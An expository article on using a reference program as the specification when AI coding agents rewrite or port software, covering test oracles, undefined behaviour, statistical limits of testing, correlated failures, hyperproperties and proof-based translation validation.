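# Using an existing program as the specification for AI coding agents

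## What it means to use a program as a specification

A specification describes what a piece of software should do. Programmers build from it, and testers check the result against it. It is usually a document, but a working program can also serve as the specification for a new program that should behave the same way. The existing program is called the reference implementation, or the reference for short, and the new program is called the rewrite. A port is a rewrite in another programming language that keeps the structure of the original.

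Programmers have made ports by hand for decades, and coding agents can now do the work too. A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it judges a task done. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reported that individual developers on its staff had used agents to migrate ten code packages in one month, each tens to hundreds of thousands of lines long. It also described how Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, was moved from the language Zig to Rust. Anthropic sells these agents and so has an interest in reporting success, but its explanation of why they suit this work is plausible. It says that the old code is "a great spec" and that an agent can check its work against the old program for days without a person settling each question.

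Any written specification leaves some cases undefined, such as an empty file or the date 30 February. A working program does something in each of these cases, and anyone can run it to find out what. Written specifications also "rapidly fall out of date when they exist at all", according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015).

### The oracle problem

Testing a program requires an input and a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether the resulting output is right. Computers have become good at producing inputs after nearly four decades of research, but Barr and colleagues found that automating oracles had received much less attention. Without an oracle, a person has to check each output, a difficulty known as the oracle problem.

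With a reference program, the tester can run both programs on the same input and accept the rewrite if the outputs agree. Older practices rest on the same idea. A pseudo-oracle is a second version of a program, written independently by another team or in a different language, so that testers can compare the two. N-version programming runs several such versions and chooses the answer by vote. Regression testing compares a new version of a program with the previous one, on the assumption that everything the previous version did was correct. A rewrite by an agent that has read the reference is closer to regression testing, because the two programs are not independent. When their outputs agree, the rewrite is correct only if the reference is.

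Barr and colleagues compare the oracle in use, *D*, with the ground truth, *G*, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. *D* is sound if every behaviour *a* it accepts is right (*D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*), and complete if it accepts every behaviour that is right (*G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*). An oracle that requires the reference program's exact output can be both unsound and incomplete. If the reference has a bug, the oracle accepts a copy of the bug and rejects the correct answer. If several outputs would be equally good, it rejects all but one.

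### What the agent can see

In the migrations that Anthropic describes, the agent reads the reference program's source code, including its names, comments and division into files. These can carry information that no output contains. In one of Anthropic's examples, a Zig function returns a block of memory that the caller must later release, and only a comment records this requirement. Code that never releases the memory still compiles, and the leak appears only when the program runs. Reading the source also has a drawback, because an agent that translates line by line will tend to translate the mistakes too.

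An agent may instead be allowed only to run the program, as in MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. The agent has the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original with any arguments and observe the output, but it cannot read the source. It has to design its own structure, and it sees how the original behaves only on the inputs it tries or finds in the examples.

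An agent that has only a program's recorded outputs cannot try new inputs, so it has to infer the program from the recorded pairs of input and output. Barr and colleagues describe work by the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker that treats this as the reverse of testing, in which a tester starts from a program and looks for revealing pairs. By Weyuker's standard, the pairs are adequate only if the program inferred from them is equivalent both to the original and to what the original was meant to do. This standard is hard to meet because any finite set of pairs fits many different programs, including a lookup table that can only return the recorded answers. Epoch AI guards against lookup tables with held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works.

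### What the person wants to keep

The person who orders the rewrite has to decide what to keep from the old program. One option is to copy everything, including the bugs, which engineers call bug-for-bug compatibility. Mike Krieger of Anthropic took a similar approach when he ported an internal tool from Python to TypeScript, treating any change in behaviour as a bug to fix. This makes sense when other software depends on the old program in ways nobody fully knows.

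A person may instead want only the behaviour that the original programmers intended. The agent then needs something besides the reference, such as documentation or somebody to ask, to tell intended behaviour from mistakes.

A rewrite is often meant to keep a program's behaviour and improve something else. Anthropic suggests that a year of patches for memory bugs, or one chronic bottleneck, can now justify a migration. Moving to Rust addresses the memory bugs because the Rust compiler rejects ordinary code that frees the same memory twice or uses it after freeing it. Krieger's bottleneck was the build, where packaging the tool took roughly eight minutes per platform before the port and about two seconds after it.

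A rewrite with deliberate changes needs an amended oracle. Barr and colleagues give the form for a program whose requirements have changed:

*D*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*a*) = Δ*D*(*a*) where the change applies, and *D*ₒₗ𝒹(*a*) everywhere else.

The old program supplies *D*ₒₗ𝒹. Somebody has to write Δ*D*, the list of intended differences, because the old program does not contain it.

### Accidents and omissions

A program used as a specification contains too much. Its observable behaviour is everything a user or a comparison can detect, such as output text, files written, and the exit code that signals success or failure. Some of that behaviour is intended and some is accidental, and users come to rely on both. Google's book on software engineering calls this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by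 somebody", whatever the documentation promises.

The book's example is a hash table, a data structure that stores each item at a place computed from the item's content. A Python program puts five words, from "apple" to "eggplant", into a hash-based set and prints them, and "durian" comes out first and "banana" last. Nobody chose that order, and there are good reasons to change it, such as adopting a faster algorithm or protecting against certain attacks. But some programs will depend on it. Some languages shuffle the order to prevent this, and some code now uses the shuffling as a crude source of random numbers. MaskRay's *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) describes the same problem in compilers. If a compiler depends on the order in which a sorting routine happens to leave equal elements, its output can change when the sorting routine does.

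An agent that has only the program cannot tell whether such an order matters. If it reproduces the order, the rewrite may permanently preserve an accident. If it doesn't, comparing the two programs will show a difference, and a person will have to find out whether anyone cares.

The program also doesn't show which of its behaviors are required. It produces results in one order but doesn't record whether another order would have been acceptable. It may cut names off at 40 characters without indicating whether the limit was a legal requirement or a guess. Comments sometimes explain these choices, which can't be learned from the outputs alone.

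### A worked example: the average of two integers

These difficulties already arise in a C function with a single line of work to do:

```c
int32_t average(int32_t a, int32_t b) {
    return (a + b) / 2;
}
```

A signed 32-bit integer can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. If *a* and *b* are both 2,000,000,000, their sum is 4,000,000,000, which does not fit. On typical machines the sum wraps around, which subtracts 2³² (4,294,967,296) and leaves −294,967,296. The function then halves this and returns −147,483,648 as the average of two positive numbers.

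The C standard does not require this result or any other, because signed integer overflow is undefined behaviour. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft from the C committee's study group on the subject, quotes the standard's definition of the term as behaviour on which it "imposes no requirements". The omission is deliberate, because checking for every such error would slow programs down, and a compiler can produce faster code if it can assume that overflow never happens.

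Svoboda illustrates this with the expression (x * 4) / 4. For unsigned integers the standard requires wrapping, so an x of 2,000,000,000 becomes 926,258,176. For signed integers the compiler may cancel the two operations and leave x unchanged. Similarly, if both arguments of the averaging function are visibly the same variable, the compiler may reduce (a + a) / 2 to a, and the answer is then 2,000,000,000. The result therefore depends on the compiler and its settings as well as the source code. Many programs still rely on signed integers wrapping. According to Svoboda's *Defining Undefined Behavior* (2019), their developers learn that the behaviour is undefined only when they port the code to a new platform.

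Suppose an agent now translates the function into Python or Rust. Python integers do not overflow. They grow as far as memory allows, as *PEP 237* (Zadka and van Rossum, 2001) proposed. Python also has two division operators, introduced in *PEP 238*. The `/` operator keeps the fraction, and `//` rounds down. C instead discards the fraction, which rounds negative results up.

In Rust, integer overflow counts as a programmer's error but always has a defined outcome. According to Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe*, debug builds, which developers use while working, must stop with an error. Other builds may stop or wrap around. The default release build, which goes to users, wraps around. Rust's *Exploit Mitigations* demonstrates this with a program that adds 1 to 255 in an 8-bit integer. The debug build halts, and the release build prints 0.

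| Version | a = b = 2,000,000,000 | a = −3, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| C, typical machine, with wrapping | −147,483,648 | −1 |
| Python with `//` | 2,000,000,000 | −2 |
| Python with `/` | 2,000,000,000.0 | −1.5 |
| Rust, debug build | stops with an error | −1 |
| Rust, default release build | −147,483,648 | −1 |

Whether a rewrite is faithful depends on what it is compared with. For inputs of two billion, only the Rust release build matches the compiled C program. Every rewrite is consistent with the C standard, because the standard allows any result on overflow. Judged by the evident purpose of a function called "average", Python has the right answer, and the Rust debug build at least avoids returning a wrong one. The Python versions also differ from C on ordinary numbers. For −3 and 0, nothing overflows and the C standard requires −1, but neither Python version returns it.

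*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that the binary search in Java's standard library had contained this bug, in the expression (low + high) / 2, for about nine years before it broke someone's program. An equivalent line appeared in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*, in a program that Bentley had proved correct and then tested. The error shows up only in arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, which were inconceivable when the book came out. If someone had ported the Java library during those nine years and preserved its arithmetic, the port would have inherited the bug, and comparing the two programs would not have revealed it.

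Repairing a bug can introduce a new one. Bloch recommends low + (high − low) / 2, which is correct for array positions because they are never negative. In a general averaging function, it overflows when the inputs are −2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, where the original correctly returns 0.

### The properties at stake

A rewrite can match its reference in one respect and fall short in another. The evidence on rewrites bears on six classes of property:

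- output on ordinary inputs
- output on rare or invalid inputs, such as the two billions above or a damaged file
- speed and memory use
- security, meaning how well the program withstands someone who is trying to abuse it
- structure and maintainability, meaning how easily people can understand and change the code
- intent, meaning whether the program does what its makers and users wanted.

A program's properties differ in how far a machine can check them. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) argues that a coding agent cannot be trusted with any aspect of the work that no automatic check constrains. Regehr, a computer scientist who builds testing tools, draws on experience and a handful of cases, so this is more an informed opinion than a measurement. There are many ways to check for correct output and speed, though a fixed set of tests is a weak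 check. A C compiler that Claude wrote had passed a demanding existing test suite but still had 34 easy-to-find bugs that made it translate programs incorrectly. Its optimizations also did little to speed up the translated programs, and Regehr guesses that they would have worked better if the agent had been given a measure of speed to work against. A reference program can supply a baseline for such a measure.

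Automatic checks cover only part of security. Testing a program with generated inputs exposes many flaws, but it may miss the misuse of a cryptographic library. Regehr knows of no good automatic check for architecture or maintainability. An agent building JustHTML, a Python program for reading web pages, worked against a large existing test suite but produced a structure so poor that the project's author had to guide it through a reorganisation by hand. A reference program written in another style, or written badly, would not have helped with that. Comparing outputs also cannot check intent, except where the reference already does what people wanted.

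## What agreement between two programs shows in theory

Suppose a tester runs a reference program and its rewrite on the same input and checks only whether the outputs match. Assume for now that the input has exactly one right output. Each program either produces it or does not, which gives four cases.

| | Rewrite right | Rewrite wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | outputs agree | outputs differ |
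| Reference wrong | outputs differ | outputs agree if both make the same mistake, otherwise they differ |

If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. If they agree, either both are right or both make the same mistake, so comparing outputs can't detect a fault copied from the reference program. For example, the C averaging function and the release build of its Rust version give the same wrong average for two billion and two billion.

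The same reasoning gives an inequality. Let *r* be the chance that the reference is wrong on an input, *w* the chance that the rewrite is wrong, and *d* the chance that their outputs differ. Whenever the rewrite is wrong, either the outputs differ or the reference is wrong too, so

*w* ≤ *r* + *d*.

Comparing the programs gives evidence only about *d*. If *d* is zero, *w* equals *r*, so the rewrite is exactly as reliable as the reference. Evidence about *r* must come from elsewhere, such as years of use.

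### Equivalence and refinement

Many inputs have more than one acceptable output. Let *S*(*x*) be the set of behaviours that the reference allows on input *x*, and *R*(*x*) the set that the rewrite can produce. The programs are equivalent if *R*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) for every *x*. The rewrite is a refinement of the reference if *R*(*x*) is a nonempty subset of *S*(*x*) for every *x*. A refinement may drop some of the behaviours that the reference allows, but it may not add any.

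If a program may print five words in any of their 120 possible orders, a rewrite that always prints them alphabetically is a refinement but not equivalent. But a rewrite that may print them in any order is not a refinement if the reference must print them alphabetically. Undefined behaviour in C is an extreme case, because the standard allows any behaviour, so *S*(*x*) contains every possible behaviour and any result is a refinement.

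To test for refinement, somebody has to supply *S*(*x*) from a language standard, a manual or a decision about what matters, because running the reference does not reveal the whole set.

### Why no procedure can decide equivalence in general

No method can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Such a method would make testing unnecessary, but it would also solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

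The argument builds two simple programs from an arbitrary program *P* with a fixed input. Program *A* accepts a whole number *x* and always returns 0. Program *B* accepts *x*, runs *P* for *x* steps, and returns 1 if *P* has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Both programs always finish. If *P* never stops, *B* always returns 0 and is equivalent to *A*. If *P* stops, *B* returns 1 for every large enough *x*. Anyone who could decide whether *A* and *B* are equivalent could therefore decide whether *P* stops.

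The construction also shows why no fixed number of tests is enough for every pair of programs. If *P* stops after a trillion steps, *A* and *B* agree on every input smaller than a trillion.

Despite this result, proof tools can establish equivalence for many pairs of programs. Real computers also have finite memory, so a tester could in principle try every input, but in practice there are soon too many to try. The averaging function takes two 32-bit integers, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. At a billion comparisons a second, trying them all would take about 585 years.

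### What a run of agreeing tests establishes

A tester who cannot try every input can draw a random sample. Suppose the two programs differ on a randomly drawn input with probability *p*, and the tester draws *n* inputs independently. The chance of seeing no difference is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the complement, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs.

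To find the 95% upper limit, set the chance of seeing no difference to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

*p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

After a million tests without a difference, the upper limit on the rate of differences is three in a million at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. At 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6 in a million. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives 4,600 as the number of failure-free trials needed for 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and 46,000 for one in ten thousand. Engineers completed such a test on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain.

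The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose a tester compares the C averaging function with a Python version on pairs of numbers between 0 and 1,000. The programs will agree on every pair, and the bound will be valid for numbers in that range, but it doesn't cover larger ones. If the tester draws from the full 32-bit range instead, about a quarter of pairs will overflow, and the tester will see a difference almost at once. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about reliability figures in general: a figure describes a program in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert it for another.

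Repairs also affect which trials count. When a test exposes a difference and the agent changes the rewrite, the change may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and colleagues describe the cautious policy of treating the repaired program as new and counting only the trials since the last repair. If an agent keeps repairing the program until it matches on a fixed set of a million inputs, the tester needs a fresh sample to establish the three-in-a-million bound, because the agent has shaped the program to fit the original inputs.

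The bound on *d* also limits how far the reference's record of reliability applies to the rewrite. Suppose long use has shown that the reference fails on fewer than one request in a hundred million. If a million fresh tests then show no difference between the programs, the inequality *w* ≤ *r* + *d* guarantees only that the rewrite fails on fewer than about three requests in a million, which is about 300 times weaker than the guarantee for the reference.

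### Behaviour triggered by one input in a billion

If two programs differ on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of exposing the difference. Raising that chance to 95% takes three billion tests. At a thousand tests a second, this would take about 35 days, which is feasible for a small program but takes a lot of computing for a large one. A service that handles a billion requests a day would receive an input that triggers the difference about once a day.

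Large programs normally contain faults that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and colleagues cite an analysis of problem reports on large IBM systems in which about a third of the reported faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults surface because many customers run the same software.

Deliberate triggers are much harder to find by random testing. Suppose a rewrite behaves differently only when a certain 64-bit field holds one particular value. A tester who draws the field at random would need about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ tests for a 95% chance of hitting that value, which would take 1.75 million years at a million tests a second. An attacker who knows the value can send it every time. The 3/*n* bound doesn't cover such attacks because it assumes that inputs come from the tester's distribution.

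### The limits for critical software

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, applied this arithmetic to software on which lives depend. Their example is a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

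They also examined reliability growth models, a popular shortcut that uses the failure rates seen during debugging to predict the rate after the latest repair. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

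These figures assume ten inputs a second, as in flight control. Butler and Finelli calculated that the expected test time falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because such systems are rarely real-time, but many programs that people want to rewrite, such as nightly batch jobs, resemble it. Butler and Finelli also warned that testing is often slower than normal running because somebody must determine whether each answer is correct. A reference program removes much of that delay.

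Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts with no information, the chance that a program will run for a further time *t* after running without failure for a time *t*₀ is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. A much stronger conclusion requires a strong prior belief, and Littlewood and Strigini asked what could justify such a belief.

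One candidate is the record of the method that produced the program. If a method has succeeded in all of its *n* previous uses, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes that each project resembles the previous ones. The same caution applies to a coding agent that has completed ten successful rewrites. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a clean test run raises confidence, but not to the levels that aircraft and railway systems require.

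Testing is still useful at ordinary levels of reliability. A modest test campaign can demonstrate a failure rate of one in ten thousand, which is good enough for many programs.

### Why independent programs fail together

If the two programs almost never made a mistake on the same input, their agreement would be strong evidence that both were right. Supporters of N-version programming hoped to make shared mistakes that rare by keeping the programming teams apart. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why separating the teams is not enough.

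They imagine the population of programs that programmers might write for a given specification. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of those programs that fail on input *x*. Later authors call θ the difficulty function, since a high value means that programmers tend to get that input wrong. A randomly picked program fails on a randomly drawn input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.

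Now pick two programs independently. On a particular input *x*, the choice of the first has no effect on the second, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, and therefore

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what someone would predict by assuming that failures are independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

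Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. A single program then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. But both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on the hard 1% of inputs, so they fail together on one input in ten thousand. If one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.1% to 10%.

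Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under one of two conditions, picked at random. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under the first condition and 0.6 under the second, so each lands tails half the time overall. Neither coin influences the other, but because they share the same condition, both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

The effect grows when many programs vote. In an example with invented but plausible difficulties, Eckhardt and Lee needed 17 programs to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, when five would have been enough if they failed independently. Adding voters even makes a wrong majority more likely on any input where more than half of the population fails.

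The model explains why separately written programs fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. The Knight-Leveson experiment first found this pattern with human programmers, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found it with coding agents. In the 2026 study, 429 inputs caused two or more of the 48 agent-written programs to fail, against about 115 expected under independence.

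### Different methods and different mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two programs to come from different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θ₁] E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

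The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the earlier example, if the second method has trouble with a completely different 1% of inputs, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the programs fail together on one input in 20,000.

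Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real project, convenient as that would be. The data from the Knight-Leveson experiment gave a positive correlation. The only negative correlation Littlewood and colleagues knew of came from an experiment with errors planted by the researchers, a case they called contrived. Measuring the covariance requires many programs from each method, which nobody has outside an experiment.

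### A rewrite depends on its reference

Both models assume that nothing passes between the two developments. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, dropped this assumption. They let *E* stand for any influences that reach both developments, such as a correction to the specification or a shared set of test cases. For a single input *x*,

P(both fail on *x*) = θ₁(*x*) θ₂(*x*) + Cov(θ₁(*x* | *E*), θ₂(*x* | *E*)).

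In the earlier models, two programs failed independently once the input was fixed. Here their failures can be dependent even on a fixed input, because the same influence can make the same mistake more or less likely in both developments.

When an agent writes a program by reading the reference, the reference is such an influence, and usually the largest. Suppose 10% of programmers would write a reference that fails on a particular hard input. An agent that translates the reference perfectly also reproduces its faults, so both programs fail on that input with probability 0.1. Two programs written independently would both fail with probability 0.01. The difference of 0.09 is the covariance between the two programs' failures.

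The following table applies each assumption to the running example, in which each program fails on one input in a thousand. The last column gives the largest share of the rewrite's failures that a comparison could miss. The actual share may be smaller, because the two programs can give different wrong outputs for the same input.

| Relation between the two programs | Both fail on | Failures hidden, at most |
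|---|---|---|
| failures independent | 1 input in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| separate authors, same hard inputs | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| separate authors, half the hard inputs shared | 1 in 20,000 | 5% |
| separate authors, no hard inputs shared | none | none |
| rewrite copies every fault | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

Dependence between two programs can be useful. Salako and Strigini treat contact between development teams as a trade-off, since it can make each program more reliable but also make it more likely that when one fails, the other does too. A person who orders a rewrite wants the agent to carry over what the old program does correctly, including years of undocumented repairs for rare cases. This makes comparing the two programs less informative, because the comparison can reveal mistakes that the agent introduced but not those it inherited.

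An agent that reads a program's source code can copy its faults, even on inputs that nobody has tried. An agent that can only run the program may avoid some of those faults or add new ones. Either way, comparing the agent's version with the original on the right input would show a difference.

Debugging can make the programs still more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies how debugging can reduce the diversity between separate versions while making them more reliable. Debugging against a reference can reduce diversity more directly. If the rewrite is right on some input and the reference is wrong, their outputs differ, and an agent instructed to remove all differences will change the correct program to match the faulty one. The input then moves from a cell of the four-case table where the comparison detects an error to one where it doesn't. Only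 a person who knows the right answer, or a document that gives it, can prevent this.

### Properties that no single run can show

Each test so far has consisted of one input and a verdict on the outputs. Some properties cannot be checked this way, no matter how many inputs the tester tries.

Computer scientists call the record of one run a trace. Many requirements, such as "the program never writes outside its own folder", are trace properties, which can be checked by examining each trace separately. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) showed in *Hyperproperties* that some important requirements are not trace properties, and introduced the name hyperproperty for a requirement on the whole set of traces. Their examples include the rule that secret information must not leak, and service-level agreements. A service-level agreement might limit average response time, and one slow run does not break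 that limit.

Checking that a program keeps a secret requires comparing its runs. In *Temporal Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner describes secrecy policies as comparing the outputs of runs with different values of a secret input. If an outsider can tell the runs apart, the program has leaked something about the secret.

Suppose a function checks a guess against a secret password of eight lowercase letters. The reference always compares all eight letters before it answers. The rewrite stops at the first mismatch, which is faster and the natural way to write the loop. Both correctly return "yes" or "no" for every guess, so comparing their outputs reveals no difference, even if the tester tries every possible input.

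But the rewrite takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right. An attacker who can measure the time precisely can try up to 26 letters in the first position, keep the one that takes longest, and move on to the next position. This takes at most 208 guesses, compared with up to 209 billion for blind guessing. The leak comes from how the running time varies with the secret, so no single running time is harmful on its own.

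Adding running time to the comparison may not reveal a leak. A rewrite in another language will rarely match the reference's timing exactly, and often the purpose is to make the program faster. The tester must therefore tolerate differences in running time, and can miss one caused by a leak.

Refinement does not necessarily preserve secrecy either. According to Kestrel's *Hyperproperties Project*, a secure system can have an insecure refinement, because removing some of the permitted traces can break a hyperproperty. Suppose a specification allows a program to output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. The reference program picks one at random, so its output reveals nothing about the secret. A rewrite that always outputs the last bit of the secret is a valid refinement, because both outputs are permitted, but it reveals that bit on every run.

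A tester can look for leaks of this kind by running the rewrite several times with the same public input but different secrets, and comparing the runs. This test does not require the reference.

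## Proofs that a rewrite matches its reference

Even the small averaging function has too many possible inputs to test one by one. A proof can cover all of them without running the function, because it treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra.

The main technique for such proofs comes from work on compilers. Proving that a large compiler never makes a mistake is very hard, so in 1998 Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed translation validation, which checks each translation after the compiler produces it. The method doesn't depend on how the translator works, so it suits language models. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) note in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* that these models follow no fixed procedure that anyone could verify in advance.

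### Turning two programs into one question

Compilers for C, Rust and several other languages share a toolkit called LLVM. They translate source code into LLVM's intermediate language, improve it there, and then produce machine code. LLVM's developers use a tool called Alive2 to check proposed improvements. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Alive2 encodes the old and new versions of a function as logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

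Suppose a programmer replaces (a + b) / 2 in the averaging function with a + (b − a) / 2, the version that Bloch recommends for array positions. The check then has four steps:

1. Treat *a* and *b* as unknown 32-bit numbers.
2. Write each version's result as a formula in *a* and *b*, along with the condition that makes it undefined. The old result is undefined if *a* + *b* does not fit in 32 bits, and the new one if *b* − *a* does not fit.
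3. Ask the solver for values of *a* and *b* that give a defined result in the old version and an undefined or different result in the new one.
4. Read the answer. Any values that the solver returns are a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, the new version is a refinement of the old one. If it runs out of time, the question stays open.

One counterexample is *a* = 3 and *b* = 0. The old version returns 1, but the new version returns 3 + (−3) / 2 = 3 − 1 = 2, because C rounds −1.5 up to −1. In a binary search, however, *a* and *b* always satisfy 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*. If the programmer adds this precondition to the question, no counterexample remains and the proof succeeds.

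When both inputs are two billion, the two versions typically return different numbers, but the proof still holds because the old sum overflows, and any result then counts as a refinement. Alive2 would also accept a version that returned 7 for those inputs. A rewrite with a valid proof can therefore still break software that relied on the old sum wrapping around.

### Loops and the bound

Loops are harder to encode because a formula has a fixed length, while a loop may run any number of times. Alive2 handles them by bounded checking, which replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. *Unbounded Software Model Checking with Incremental SAT-Solving* (2018) describes this bound as both what makes the problem decidable and the method's main limitation.

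With a bound of 14, the solver checks every input that sends the program around the loop at most 14 times. A rewrite that copies a name one character at a time and goes wrong at the seventeenth character would still pass. Raising the bound to 20 would expose this fault, but each extra iteration makes the formula longer, and Liao and colleagues point out that deep bounds soon make the problem intractable.

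A proof that covers any number of rounds needs an invariant, a statement that holds whenever the two loops start another round. Kim and colleagues give the example of a function that sorts a list and then looks for two equal neighbours. The invariant is that both programs hold the same sorted list and are about to compare the same pair. For a list of any length, if the invariant holds at the start of a round, either both programs stop with the same answer or both move on to the next pair, where it holds again.

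Finding invariants and writing such proofs used to require specialists. They work in proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. Language models can now do much of the writing. Liao and colleagues built a tool, Trivet, that generates the outline of a Lean proof and has a model fill in the gaps. They tested it on 148 changes to LLVM code, half valid and half faulty. Trivet proved all 74 valid changes correct, including ten on which Alive2 had run out of time, and disproved 73 of the 74 faulty ones.

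### Galápagos: variants of small C functions

Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) combined a language model with Alive2 in *Galápagos*, an early attempt to automate N-version programming. They chose 30 functions from six widely used C projects, including FFmpeg and OpenSSL. The functions were 2 to 34 lines long, with a median of 10, and none called other functions or had side effects. For each function, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten variants in C and ten in Go. Both languages compile to LLVM's intermediate language, so Alive2 could compare a Go variant with its C reference.

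| | C variants | Go variants |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 300 | 300 |
| Compiled inside the project | 288 | 229 |
| Passed the project's tests | 248 | 207 |
| Proved equivalent | 97 | 73 |

Of the 455 variants that passed the tests, Alive2 proved only 170 equivalent. Some of the other 285 may be correct, because Galápagos also discards a variant if the checker runs out of time or memory. But some had faults that the tests missed. For example, one function from the cryptography library libsodium adds its two inputs and then adds twice the product of their lower 32 bits. For the inputs 131,074 and 51,111,936, the reference returns 13,398,943,041,538, but a variant returns 7,235,012,610. A program would return the second number if it kept only the lowest 32 bits of the product, a mistake that has no effect when the product fits in 32 bits.

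### Verified translation from C to Rust

Most tools that translate C to Rust check the result only by testing. VERT is an exception. It mechanically converts the C program to Rust through WebAssembly, a low-level format, then compares the language model's translation with this version, first by random testing and then by bounded checking. *Heimdall* (2026) translates eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, and accepts a translation only if a symbolic check finds it equivalent to the original.

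Kim and colleagues' tool, R2C2, removes the bound. It compiles the C program and its Rust translation to LLVM's intermediate language, and an AI agent then writes a Rocq proof that the Rust version refines the C version. The proof must account for the two languages storing the same data differently. A C array is a block of memory, while Rust's usual list type is a record containing an address, a length and a capacity. R2C2 relates both to the abstract list they represent, so the proof can show that sorting the C array and sorting the Rust list have the same effect.

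In a test on translations of 519 C programs, R2C2 proved 486 translations correct. Most of the programs were short algorithms, with an average length of 13 lines and a maximum of 154. The cases R2C2 settled took an average of 23 minutes and cost an average of $2.91. The most expensive, a program with three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours and cost $44. Another seven programs used features that R2C2 does not support.

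R2C2 reported a counterexample for each of the remaining 26 translations, and three of these were genuine. In one, the C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, so the program copies three characters and continues. The Rust version truncates the length in the same way but then goes through the whole string, and it stops with an error when it runs past the end of its list. No practical loop bound would reach this case, and few testers would try a string of four billion characters. The other two differences arise only when the computer runs out of memory.

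The 23 false alarms came from undefined behaviour. The C compiler had already given an overflow or an invalid array access a definite result, and R2C2 then required the Rust version to reproduce it, even though the C standard does not require that result. A person therefore has to review each counterexample.

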